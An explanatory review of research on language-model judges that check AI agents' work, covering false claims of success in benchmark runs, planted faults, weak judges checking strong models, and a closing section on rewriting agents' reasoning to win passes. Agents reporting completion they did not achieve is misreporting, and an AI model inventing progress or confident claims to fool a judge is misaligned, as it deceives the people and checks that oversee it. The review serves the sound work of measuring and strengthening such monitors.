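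False successes made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the result. The share also varied by agent, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

A weakness of the labelling rule is that it never checks whether the claimed action took place. If an agent cancels a reservation against the airline's policy and truthfully reports the cancellation, the rule counts a false success, because the run failed and the last message claims completion. A judge needs to know the policy to catch that failure, because the claim is true.

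The second collection has 1,879 failed runs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate personal apps for email, music, payments and shopping. These agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, and the benchmark's tests then check what the agents changed, so the labels don't depend on anybody's wording. The agent had recorded a success in 1,425 of the runs (76%).

### How the judges scored

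Five judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) read about 300 of the tau2-bench runs. Each used five prompts. One showed the full run, one left out the agent's last message, one added a checklist, one removed everything the agent had written, and one required the judge to go through the run turn by turn.

Of the 25 combinations, Sonnet 4.5 without the last message was best at separating false successes from real ones, with an AUROC of 0.640. Five combinations scored slightly below 0.5, the score expected from a coin flip. Each comparison used only about 200 runs, so an AUROC near 0.6 has a margin of error of roughly 0.08 either way, and most of the differences between prompts could be due to chance.

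Advani then gave three of the judges the benchmark's task specification, including the list of expected actions. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.632, up from 0.576 with the otherwise identical prompt but no better than its best result without the specification. GPT-4o rose from 0.488 to 0.529, and Llama stayed at 0.53. Advani concludes that judges "do not lack information, they fail to use it". This is good evidence of a failure to use information, because a judge with the expected actions in its prompt only had to look for them among the agent's tool calls. However, Advani describes cutting each tool result to 300 characters when converting the runs to text. If the judges read that version, they may have lacked some of the evidence.

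On AppWorld, three judges read 200 runs and none had an AUROC above 0.54. This is much weaker evidence against judges, because all 200 runs had failed. Half were false successes and half were honest failures, so a perfect judge of task completion would have given every run the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5. The judges also saw only the agent's calls, such as a request to fetch a shopping cart, and not the results.

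### What judges take for completion

Advani attributes the tau2-bench result to the wording of agents' final messages. Among failed runs, three judges gave suspicion scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the last message claimed success than when it admitted failure. Part of that gap is sensible, since an agent's admission of failure is good evidence that it failed.

In a small experiment, GPT-4o rewrote the last message of honest failures as a confident report of success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs. Confident language therefore sways judges, but it can't be the whole problem. When Advani removed the last message, Sonnet's AUROC rose only from 0.576 to 0.640, and DeepSeek-R1's fell slightly.

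AppWorld agents write no closing message. Advani suggests that judges of their work took long, complicated sequences of calls as a sign that the work was complete. The evidence for this is weaker, because Advani reports no measurement of how length affected the verdict. On the easiest tasks, false successes also had shorter sequences than honest failures (23 calls against 37 on average), so a judge that treated length as a sign of completion would have been less likely to pass the false successes.

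### Why counting words worked better

Advani also trained simple classifiers on the same runs. They count words and two-word phrases, give less weight to common ones, and learn from labelled examples which ones go with false success. They reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks that were not in the training data, and 0.95 on AppWorld, where they counted calls instead of words. If people could review only 10% of the tau2-bench runs, the runs picked by the classifier would include 72% of the false successes, while those picked by the best judge would include 13%.

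The classifiers have an advantage because they were trained on labelled examples from the same setting, even though they verify nothing. A judge has to decide from general knowledge how far to trust a phrase like "your refund has been processed". In AppWorld, for example, runs that repeatedly fetched payment records and then stopped tended to be false successes, while runs that placed the same order two or three times tended to be honest failures.

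The tau2-bench labels also made the classifier's task easier. The labelling rule requires every false success to contain a phrase that claims completion. Successful runs don't need one, and many tasks in this benchmark call for a refusal, so a correct refusal that ends with "I cannot" counts as a success. Phrases that claim completion can therefore help a classifier pick out false successes, even though they make a judge more likely to pass the run.

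Advani checked for this problem. Removing the classifier's 30 most useful terms lowered its AUROC by only 0.001, and a version that never saw the last message performed almost as well as one that saw it. The AppWorld labels avoid the problem entirely, but the classifier there only had to distinguish false successes from honest failures.

These classifiers need labelled data from the setting where they will work. One trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, reached only about 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting raised that to between 0.79 and 0.83. The online shop would have to label some of its own agent's runs first. It would also need people to check the flagged runs, because half of those that the tau2-bench classifier flagged at the 10% setting were fine.

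### Catching faults that the judge could not see

In Advani's data, it is hard to tell whether a judge had the evidence it needed for a given run. Mohammadi avoided this problem by planting the faults. At the simulated refund desk, a scripted agent followed the procedure perfectly. Mohammadi copied its runs, changed one step in each copy and replayed the copy, so every faulty run has a clean counterpart. The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, with six types of fault.

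Four of the types leave the reply to the customer exactly as it was:

- the agent refunds without checking eligibility;
- the agent refunds the wrong amount;
- the agent looks up the policy for a product code that it made up;
- the agent fetches the order a second time instead of reading the policy.

A judge running on Qwen 2.5 14B, a fairly small open model, read only the request and the reply. These were identical in each faulty run and its fault-free counterpart, so the judge could not have detected the faults. It still flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, and it flagged the fault-free runs equally often.

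Whether the judge flagged a run depended on the kind of request. When a customer was due a full refund, the judge flagged 13 of 17 clean runs (76%) and 34 of 43 runs with a hidden fault (79%). For three kinds of request that the agent should escalate to a person, the judge flagged none of the runs, clean or faulty. So a type of fault seemed easy to catch if Mohammadi had planted it mostly in refunds that the judge tended to flag anyway. When Mohammadi repeated the test with the same text on a newer version of the software that runs the model, the judge flagged only 20% to 26% of the same faults.

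### Paired discrimination

Paired discrimination corrects for this. It is the share of faulty runs that a judge flags minus the share of their clean twins that it flags. It can also be computed from the pairs:

Δ = (a − b) / n,

where a is the number of pairs in which the judge flags only the faulty run, b is the number in which it flags only the clean run, and n is the number of pairs. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that flags both kinds equally often scores 0.

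Suppose the shop takes ten clean refund runs and makes a copy of each without the eligibility check. It then tries two judges:

| | Judge that reads the reply | Judge that reads every step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flags both runs | 6 pairs | 1 pair |
| Flags only the faulty run | 0 pairs | 7 pairs |
| Flags only the clean run | 0 pairs | 0 pairs |
| Flags neither run | 4 pairs | 2 pairs |
| Faults flagged | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
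| Paired discrimination | (0 − 0) / 10 = 0 | (7 − 0) / 10 = 0.7 |

The first judge cannot detect this fault, even though the share of faults it flagged (60%) is fairly close to the second judge's (80%). A judge in Mohammadi's study that ran on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B was an even more extreme case. It flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so it caught 99% of the faults, but its paired discrimination was −0.01.

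The measure depends on realistic clean runs. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) tests judges that must approve an agent's steps before they take effect, and it also matches faulty cases with clean ones. In long runs, the judges rejected correct steps from a reference solution about three times as often as correct steps that a working agent drafted. A test using only reference solutions would have made the judges look much stricter than they would be in practice.

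### Checking every step

Mohammadi then gave the 14B model every step of each run and told it to check them one by one against the desk's procedure. It flagged all 200 faults of the four hidden types and none of the 100 clean runs, which gives a paired discrimination of 1. With only 100 clean runs, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%.

The new judge differed from the old one both in what it read and in what it was supposed to do, so a follow-up experiment varied these separately. Results for the four hidden types were:

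| | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads the request and reply | 0 | −0.01 |
| Reads every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

The misses in the top row came from missing evidence, which no instruction could make up for. The judge in the bottom left cell had every step in front of it but didn't always use that evidence. It flagged all 100 refunds that skipped the check or had the wrong amount, but only 32 of 50 made-up product codes and 6 of 50 repeated lookups, because its instructions told it to report a fault only if the reply gave it a reason to.

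Even the step-checking judge missed faults that it had the evidence to catch. One of the two remaining fault types adds a false promise to the reply, such as a claim that the agent has cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the run. The judge caught this fault in 9 of 50 runs. It flagged an invented voucher in all 8 runs where it appeared, but caught the other three promises in only 1 of 42. In 11 of its 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented promise in its explanation and accepted it, even though its prompt included a procedure telling the agent to assert only what its observations supported.

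### Medical records and internet standards

A hospital version of this experiment gives similar results. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 faults in the runs of agents that work with simulated patient records, and had six open models judge the faulty runs and their clean originals. The faults include tenfold overdoses, orders for the wrong patient and skipped laboratory checks. These are the average results when the judges had instructions to examine each step:

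| What the judge reads | Discrimination, answer unchanged by the fault | Discrimination, answer changed | Clean runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Plus the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Plus the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Showing judges the record system's responses made a large difference, because without them a judge can see that an agent ordered potassium but not whether the patient's potassium was low. Showing them the agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it made them worse at noticing that an agent had misreported a laboratory value. Rewording the instructions while keeping the evidence the same changed discrimination by at most 0.10.

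Misreported values were the hardest fault for judges to detect. Judges that read everything had a discrimination of only 0.45 on them, although detecting one just requires comparing two numbers. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from judges that had called a faulty run safe. In nine of them, the judge acknowledged that the agent's value contradicted the record. This resembles the accepted promises at the refund desk, and it suggests that some misses happen after a judge has noticed the problem, when it decides whether the problem matters.

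Both experiments used fairly small open models. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, found unused evidence in larger commercial ones. They asked judges to review answers that cite internet standards, some of which newer standards had replaced. The judges read the titles, dates and summaries of both the old and the new standard, from which they could usually infer the replacement. Shah and colleagues then added one line from a deliberately incomplete record, which listed the old standard as still in force. The table gives the number of errors caught out of 24:

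| Judge | Both texts | Plus "in force" | Plus "in force" and a warning that the record is incomplete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |

The two texts were the same in every column, so the judges still had the evidence they had used before. Most passed the answer without comment. Trusting an official record over an inference from two summaries is often reasonable, and these three judges caught every error when the record was correct. But a true line that read only "no replacement recorded" misled them almost as much.

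With the warning, the judges again caught the errors they had missed, but they also raised false alarms again. GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to 8 of 48 answers that cited an older standard still in force, as it had with no record. With the unqualified record, it had objected to none. The judges seem to have switched between following the record and ignoring it, without weighing it against the texts. In a further test, Shah and colleagues let judges report a conflict between the record and the texts. Gemini did so in 14 of the 24 cases, so it had detected many of the problems it had been passing without comment. GPT-5.5 used the option twice and Claude never did.

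### Why did step-by-step checking fail on tau2-bench?

Mohammadi's step-checking judge had a perfect score on the hidden faults, while none of Advani's judges scored above 0.59 when told to go through a run turn by turn. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap.

Mohammadi's judge had a procedure to check each step against. Advani asked the judge to note what the agent said and what the tools returned, but gave it no rules for what should have happened. Advani did give some judges the expected actions, but only with the plain prompt, never with the instruction to go turn by turn. Rules are not always enough, since Im's small judge passed forbidden changes on the same benchmark even with the airline's policy in its prompt.

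The turn-by-turn prompt asked for an analysis followed by a verdict, but the general instructions told the judge to output only the verdict, so some judges may have skipped the analysis. This can't explain the results of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which scored 0.535 and 0.513, because they reason before answering whatever the format.

The faults at the refund desk were probably easier to catch. Its runs have about six steps and a single planted departure from a perfect script, while tau2-bench failures occur naturally in longer conversations. Mohammadi's data supports this explanation. When a model ran the refund desk instead of the script, 13 of its 60 runs failed the fixed-rule check, and the step-checking judge caught only 6 of those. In the other 7, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and sent a reply that read as though it had resolved the case, much like Advani's false successes.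 The judge had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops, but in those runs the agent told the customer that it was still looking into the matter.

Judges can catch some false claims of completion. Ghafouri planted 60 by deleting a required order from a run and leaving in the final answer's claim that it was done, and the judges caught 80% of them on average. A missing order in a short, otherwise correct run is easier to notice than a change to the wrong booking halfway through a long conversation.

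Stronger judges may also narrow the gap, since GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge in Im's study, did far better than the small one on tau2-bench without any policy. A direct test would be to run such a model on Advani's false successes with complete tool results, the policy and an instruction to check every step. None of these studies did this, so it is unclear how many of the tau2-bench misses come from missing evidence and how many from evidence the judges had but did not use.

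## Can a weaker model judge a stronger one?

A weaker judge is less capable at a task than the model whose work it judges. Companies use weaker judges because they are cheap, and no stronger judge is available for the most capable model. A weaker judge can do well if wrong answers contain something it can find and test. If they don't, the false-pass rate tends to rise as the agent gets better, even though the agent makes fewer mistakes.

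### Why checking can be easier than producing

The argument for weaker judges is that checking an answer often takes less skill than producing it. Splitting a large number into its prime factors is hard, but confirming that two factors give the right product only takes multiplication. A judge can likewise redo a sum or test a counterexample. The formula n² + n + 41 gives prime numbers for every whole number n from 0 to 39 and first fails at n = 40. Finding that failure takes a search, but if an agent claims that the formula fails at n = 39, a judge can calculate that the result is 1,601, which is prime, and reject the claim.

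A wrong diagnosis may offer nothing like this. The online shop's agent blamed the double charges on timeouts at the payment service. The real cause could instead be that two servers sometimes picked up the same order, and the extra traffic caused the timeouts. The logs would show timeouts close to the double charges in either case, and every sentence in the report would fit the logs. To reject the report, a judge would have to do most of the work of making the diagnosis, by thinking of the other explanation and knowing which record could tell the two apart, such as the name of the server that sent each charge.

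Factual claims are somewhere in between. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which models needed less exposure to a fact to verify it than to produce it, so with intermediate exposure they could check a fact they couldn't have supplied. Frontier models showed the same pattern. More reasoning didn't close the gap, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements.

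### Fifteen models judge each other

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how the strength of the answering model affects the judge, using GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Every model answered each of 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 questions about reasoning in ordinary language 64 times. Every model then judged a sample of the answers from all 15. The judge saw the question and the full solution but no answer key, and wrote out its reasoning before ruling the answer correct or incorrect. To compare the models' errors fairly, the study counted only questions that every model had got wrong at least once.

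Most judges accepted more than 70% of right answers, and the share approached 100% as the answering model got stronger. The share of wrong answers they rejected fell, and this change was much larger. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the judge, rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B is smaller than Qwen2.5-72B but better at mathematics. On one band of hard problems, it was right about 60% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%.

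These rates limit how much a pass can be worth. Since a judge can't pass more than 100% of right work, the likelihood ratio of a pass can't exceed 1 divided by the false-pass rate. The table applies this limit to two answering models, with invented figures for how often each is right:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False-pass rate of the judge | 32% | 83% |
| Highest possible likelihood ratio | 3.1 | 1.2 |
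| Chance that an answer is right (assumed) | 50% | 80% |
| Highest possible chance after a pass | 76% | 83% |

A pass is more likely to be correct when it goes to the stronger model, but almost entirely because that model's work is correct more often. The judge's pass raises the probability that the work is correct by at most three percentage points above the model's own success rate.

### Why strong models' errors are harder to catch

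Zhou, Xu and colleagues explain the decline by the kinds of errors models make. Weak models contradict themselves, make simple arithmetic mistakes or never reach an answer, and a judge can easily see these errors. A strong model is more likely to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it, which is harder to spot.

One of their problems shows the difference. Paul and Jesse each pick a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and the question is how likely the sum is to be even. The sum is even if both pick 2 (1 case in 36) or both pick an odd prime (25 in 36), so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B wrote that a 2 and an odd prime give an odd sum, then counted those cases as even and answered 100%. The Qwen2.5-72B judge identified the contradiction, calculated 13/18 and marked the answer wrong.

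GPT-4o did not count the outcome in which both people pick 2. It stated that an even sum requires two odd primes, and its remaining steps led correctly from there to 25/36. The same judge passed this answer and called its reasoning sound. The judge could have caught the error, since it had solved the problem in the other case, but it followed GPT-4o's argument instead of working out the answer itself.

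To check whether this explanation holds more widely, Zhou, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong answers for surface errors. It found fewer of them in answers from stronger models. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the result is a correlation and the errors were labeled by another model.

The decline also appeared when the judges were reasoning models or the much larger Qwen3-235B, and when the prompt told the judge to solve the problem first or to check every step. On mathematics, GPT-4o's advantage over the small Qwen2.5-7B as a judge shrank as the answering model got stronger, because both judges accepted more of that model's wrong answers.

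### Harder errors or a lenient threshold?

Another possible explanation for the decline is that a judge gives a strong model's answers higher scores, whether they are right or wrong, while still ranking the right ones higher. Suppose a judge gives a weak model's right answers about 0.7 and its wrong ones about 0.4, but gives a strong model's right answers about 0.9 and its wrong ones about 0.6. A pass mark of 0.5 separates the weak model's right answers from its wrong ones but passes everything from the strong model. Raising the pass mark to 0.75 for the strong model would separate its answers too.

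In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) tested this idea on 19 reward models, which give an answer a score instead of a written verdict. The reward models scored answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B to 500 mathematics problems. With the same threshold for both answering models, 16 of the 19 reward models passed the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. Only 9 of the 19 did so, about what chance would produce, when Iyengar set a separate threshold for each answering model so that 90% of its right answers passed.

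This result covers two models from one family on one benchmark, and it shows how many reward models favoured the larger model's errors, but not by how much. But a general shift in scores could also explain much of what Zhou, Xu and colleagues found. Their judges already passed most right answers, so extra leniency would show up mainly as false passes. If a judge's underlying scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a shift that raises the false-pass rate from 32% to 83% would raise the share of right answers passed by much less, for example from 80% to 99%.

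Fixed test suites have no threshold to adjust. Iyengar compared the original tests for a set of programming tasks with a much larger set of tests, which determined whether a program was correct. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an old, weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Ranking 17 models from strongest to weakest gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest by the share of their wrong programs that passed.

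A judge that returns only pass or fail has the same problem as a test suite, unless its user can get a score out of it. The user could ask for a confidence figure, read the probability that the model assigned to "fail" (if the provider reveals it), or repeat the call and count the fails. The user could then set the threshold so that, for example, 90% of the agent's known good reports pass, and reset it whenever the agent changes. This takes only labelled good reports, but the user would still need labelled bad ones to learn the new false-pass rate.

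None of this helps if the judge's scores don't separate right work from wrong work. Repeating the call also gives little information if the judge nearly always gives the same verdict, as Im's small judge did. A stricter prompt can also shift the threshold, but its effect is hard to control. When Im added the airline's policy to the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol marked most of the correct episodes as failures.

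### Judges facing newer generators

Comparing answers in pairs avoids the threshold problem, because general leniency towards a model can't affect a judge's choice between a right and a wrong answer by that same model. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, used such pairs to study what happens to trained judges when new models come out. They trained each of three open models as a judge in three ways, which produced nine judges. The training answers came from older models that solved 17% to 26% of a set of Olympiad-style mathematics problems. The newer models in the test solved 42% to 50%.

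All nine judges did worse on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Retraining them on the newer models' answers improved their performance on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. So these judges have more trouble picking out strong models' errors, even when the threshold doesn't matter.

But some of the drop came from unfamiliarity. Singh and colleagues also tested judges trained on the newer models' answers, and eight of the nine did worse on answers from the older, weaker models. If only the strength of the judged model mattered, these judges should have found the weaker models' errors easier to spot. The average drop was 1.6 points, compared with 3.6 points for judges trained on the older models' answers and tested on the newer ones.

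These results mean the shop can't assume its judge's error rates will stay the same when it upgrades its agent. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) adds that the judge should be tested on the agent's own errors rather than artificial ones, because a judge can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones its agent tends to make. Scores on older benchmarks can mislead in the same way. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tests judges on frontier models' solutions to recent open-ended mathematics problems, whose steps people spent more than 500 hours labelling. One checking model that scored 78.3 on an earlier benchmark scored 37.3 on the same task with these solutions. The problems were harder and the models were stronger, so the drop can't be attributed to the stronger models alone.

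### Giving the judge the answer

Extra information can make up for a judge's lower ability. In *Graders should cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) call it privileged information, because the judge sees it and the model being judged doesn't. It can be a worked solution, guidance on what a good answer to that particular question must contain, earlier ratings, search results or a description of an image. A judge that has the solution can compare the answer with it instead of solving the problem itself.

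Rating guidelines raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 88.1% to 94.4% on RewardBench, a test in which the judge picks the better of two answers. They raised the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy from 82.1% to 88.0%, just 0.1 points below Pro's score without them. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote some of these guidelines from 20 rated examples per category, so helping the judge didn't always require a solution to each question.

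The effect was greater on Olympiad-level mathematics, where the judge received the full solution. Human experts compared 136 pairs of solutions, and Zhou, Arnold and colleagues measured how closely the judges' preferences correlated with theirs, from 0 for no correlation to 1 for perfect correlation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correlation rose from 0.34 without the solution to 0.71 with it. Two lighter models, Gemma 2 27B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, did better with the solution than any model did without it. However, a simple program that only compared final answers reached 0.60, so much of the benefit may come from knowing the final answer. Even with the information, the judge favoured its own answers about as much as before.

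A judge that isn't given a solution often works out its own. On hard problems that solution may be wrong, so the judge can reject correct answers even from a weaker model. Zhou, Xu and colleagues describe a case in which the small model Qwen2.5-3B correctly gave a probability as 1/3, but GPT-4o, the judge, calculated 1/5 and marked the answer wrong. In their set of hard problems, GPT-4o made this kind of mistake in 39% of the cases where it rejected a correct answer.

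### When nobody knows the answer

Privileged information is easy to supply in a benchmark, where somebody already knows the answers, but it is missing in the cases that matter most for oversight. The shop's engineers know what caused last year's incidents, but they can't tell the judge what caused this one. They assigned it to the agent because they don't know. Guidance specific to the question is often missing too, because someone has to understand the problem to know what a good answer must contain. A stronger model could write a reference solution, but it might make the same mistakes as the agent.

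The shop can still help the judge by giving it the logs, the database records and general rules, such as requiring the stated cause to explain every double charge. Mohammadi's step-checking judge needed only a fairly small model, because it could compare the full record with a procedure and each check was simple. Records help much less with a diagnosis, where the judge first has to work out which record to look at.

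*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges of Olympiad-level proofs that models had written and experts had graded. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs passed and the share of wrong proofs failed, ranged from 76.6% for the open model Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nearly all of the gap came from passing wrong proofs, which the open models did at a rate 13.3 percentage points higher on average. Their rate of failing correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points.

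Naik and colleagues read some of the false passes and found two common patterns. Sometimes the judge repeated the flawed step and approved it, as in the problem about primes. In other cases it filled a gap in the proof with its own argument, then passed the proof as though that argument had been in it.

They then had a coding agent search for better prompts, using proofs with known errors. One resulting prompt makes use of the judge's habit of filling gaps by telling it to repair the proof and to fail it if the repair was more than trivial. With a set of 12 prompts, GPT-OSS-120B identified 137 of 140 known errors at least once. Each prompt was too strict to use alone, so Naik and colleagues revised the set and combined the verdicts by vote. This raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2% on one of the three collections of proofs, about the level of the frontier models. The judge didn't need solutions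 for the new proofs, but the prompt search had relied on solutions for old ones. The shop could use its past incidents in the same way if their causes resemble those of future incidents.

### Naming the error

A judge may fail a wrong answer for a reason unrelated to the actual error. Its verdict counts as correct, but it may miss the next error of the same kind, and its explanation could lead the agent to fix the wrong thing. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) built a collection of long solutions in medicine, science, mathematics, programming and other fields, with errors marked by experts. They asked models from 2024 and 2025 whether each solution was flawed and, if so, what was wrong with it.

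The best model usually did well on both questions. On adversarially selected medical questions, where models had made the errors, the best model named the right error in 80% of flawed solutions, compared with 34% for a single clinician. On graduate-level science questions, where experts had written the flawed solutions, the best model named the first error in 69%. OpenAI's o3 named the expert's error in 79% when it also had the correct solution, so models had been missing some errors they could find with help. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling whether these science solutions were flawed, but worse at naming the error.

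Faulty reasoning was hardest to catch when it led to a correct conclusion. In one test, models read arguments that correctly stated whether a program worked but gave the wrong reasons. The best model identified the problem in 40% of these arguments and human experts in only 26%, so the reference labels are themselves uncertain. An agent's incident report can have the same flaw if the repair works but the explanation of the fault is wrong. The tests would pass, so no false conclusion would lead the judge to look more closely at the reasoning.

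Newer models also do worse when they have to give reasons. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2 told correct proofs from incorrect ones 97% of the time, but its score fell to 82% when it had to explain in detail why a proof was correct. Gemini 3's score fell from 98% to 76%, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 25 points.

### Results with 2026 models

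Stronger judges still make many mistakes on advanced mathematics, but the mix differs from that of weaker judges. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting passed 112 invalid proofs and failed 95 valid ones, while the smaller Intern-S2-Preview-35B passed 251 invalid proofs and failed 17 valid ones. Nearly all of GPT-5.5's wrong rejections came from being too strict. It also missed many errors of reasoning and structure that it rarely made in its own proofs, so its skill at writing proofs didn't fully carry over to checking them.

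A judge can also make results worse. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, had small open models answer each question four times. The usual method is to take the most common answer. Agrawal and colleagues instead let a judge choose among the different answers, and they worked out when its verdict should override the vote:

Λ > ρ(m) / ρ(c),

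where Λ is the likelihood ratio of the judge's verdict, ρ(m) is the odds that an answer with the majority's number of votes is right, and ρ(c) is the same for the answer that the judge prefers. Suppose an answer with three votes is right 75% of the time (odds of 3) and an answer with one vote 20% of the time (odds of 0.25). The judge's verdict then needs a likelihood ratio above 12. A pass from GPT-5.6 Sol in Im's study had a ratio of about 2.5, which would be far too low.

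A judge stronger than the answering models raised accuracy above the majority vote by 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points on three benchmarks. When the answering models judged their own answers with the same prompt, accuracy fell below the vote by 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points. They approved their own reasoning about ten times as often as the stronger judge approved it. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the judge's ability, because a model judging its own answers is also prone to repeat the mistakes it made when answering.

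However, a stronger judge isn't always better. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) used a second model's disagreement with an answer as a sign of error, instead of asking that model for a written verdict. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, a model of the same size from another family worked as well as a much stronger one. On open-ended factual questions, stronger models did better, probably because they knew facts that the answering model lacked.

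Even when both models are frontier models, how well one can check the other depends on the subject. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many fields, and Gemini 3.1 Pro challenged its answers. Answers that had high confidence after this exchange were right 59% of the time, and the rest 31%. The figures were 77% and 28% in mathematics, where a checker can often test individual steps, and 50% and 33% in biology and medicine. In engineering, the high-confidence answers were right less often than the others (31% against 56%), although with only 25 questions this could be chance.

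## How can text in front of the judge be made to change its verdict?

Judges make mistakes even without interference, but someone who wants a particular verdict can make those mistakes much more common. In the formula ŷ = J(x, C), that person can change the work being judged (x), the context supplied with it (C) or the judge itself (J). Most known methods change x, because the party being judged usually writes it. Outsiders can also contribute to x, since a trajectory contains the web pages, customer messages and documents the agent has read.

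### Rewriting only the agent's reasoning

Judges of web agents often read the reasoning that the agent wrote before each action, along with the actions and screenshots. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tests what happens when that reasoning is misleading and everything else stays the same. The researchers write a run of K steps as

T = ((o₁, c₁, a₁), …, (o_K, c_K, a_K)),

where o is what the agent saw at a step, c is its stated reasoning and a is its action. They had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite every c, using only what had happened up to that step, and left every o and a as it was. The agent had still clicked the same buttons and reached the same pages, so a failed run remained a failed run.

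In one task, an agent had to find a hot-spring package in Beppu, Japan, from 30 March to 2 April 2025, with breakfast and dinner. It clicked 31 March as the check-in date. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged two versions of the run, both of which included the record of that click. In the first, the agent wrote in its original reasoning that it needed to select 30 March, and Gemini noticed the wrong date and failed the run. In the second, the reasoning was rewritten so that the agent claimed it had selected 30 March and the website had confirmed the date. Gemini passed this version and explained that the agent had applied the right filters.

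In the full test, nine judges that can read images assessed 800 runs on 659 web tasks, such as shopping, booking and filling in forms. The published error rates imply that 440 of the runs had succeeded and 360 had failed. GPT-5 supplied the reference labels for 500 of the runs. One person labelled runs on 50 tasks and agreed with GPT-5 every time, but two other models' scores on the same runs imply that at most four of those runs were successful. The check therefore gives little evidence that GPT-5 can recognise a successful run.

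### Changes of style and invented progress

Two of the five rewriting methods changed only the style. One made the agent sound confident, and the other made it sound as though it were thinking each step through carefully. For both, the rewriting model was instructed not to add facts. The other three methods added misleading content, making the agent claim progress it had not made, blame a slow or confusing website for its detours, or describe the task so that its actions seemed to fulfil it.

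Invented progress had the largest effect, raising the false-pass rates of GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V by 20 to 30 percentage points, a relative rise of 70% to 100%. GPT-4o passed 29% of the failed runs before the rewriting and about 56% afterwards. A confident tone alone added 5 to 10 points, and a careful tone had less effect.

In relative terms, the false-pass rate rose more for o4-mini (117%) than for GPT-4o (94%), but o4-mini had started at only 6%. Its rate rose by 7.5 percentage points, compared with 27 for GPT-4o, so it remained by far the more reliable of the two. The "up to 90%" in the paper's abstract is also a relative increase.

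The rewriting makes a pass less reliable for a user. Before it, 79% of GPT-4o's passes were correct. If the agent had invented progress in all its failed runs and left the successful ones unchanged, about 66% would have been correct.

A judge's ordinary performance did not predict how well it resisted the rewriting. GLM-4.1V and o4-mini had almost the same F1 score, which combines the share of successful runs that a judge passes with the share of its passes that are correct. But GLM-4.1V passed 31% of failed runs before the rewriting and more than half after it, while o4-mini passed 6% before and 14% after.

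Difficulty reading images explains only part of the effect. When the researchers replaced the screenshots with written descriptions, invented progress still added 17.5 points to GPT-4o's false-pass rate.

The judges' explanations suggest that the rewriting often changed the standard they applied. One agent was supposed to report the lengths of some cruises and listed none, but the judge gave it credit for browsing extensively. Another agent failed to find a hotel and submitted a contact form instead, which the judge accepted as a reasonable workaround. In the Beppu case, the judge kept the right standard but believed the agent's account over the record of its click.

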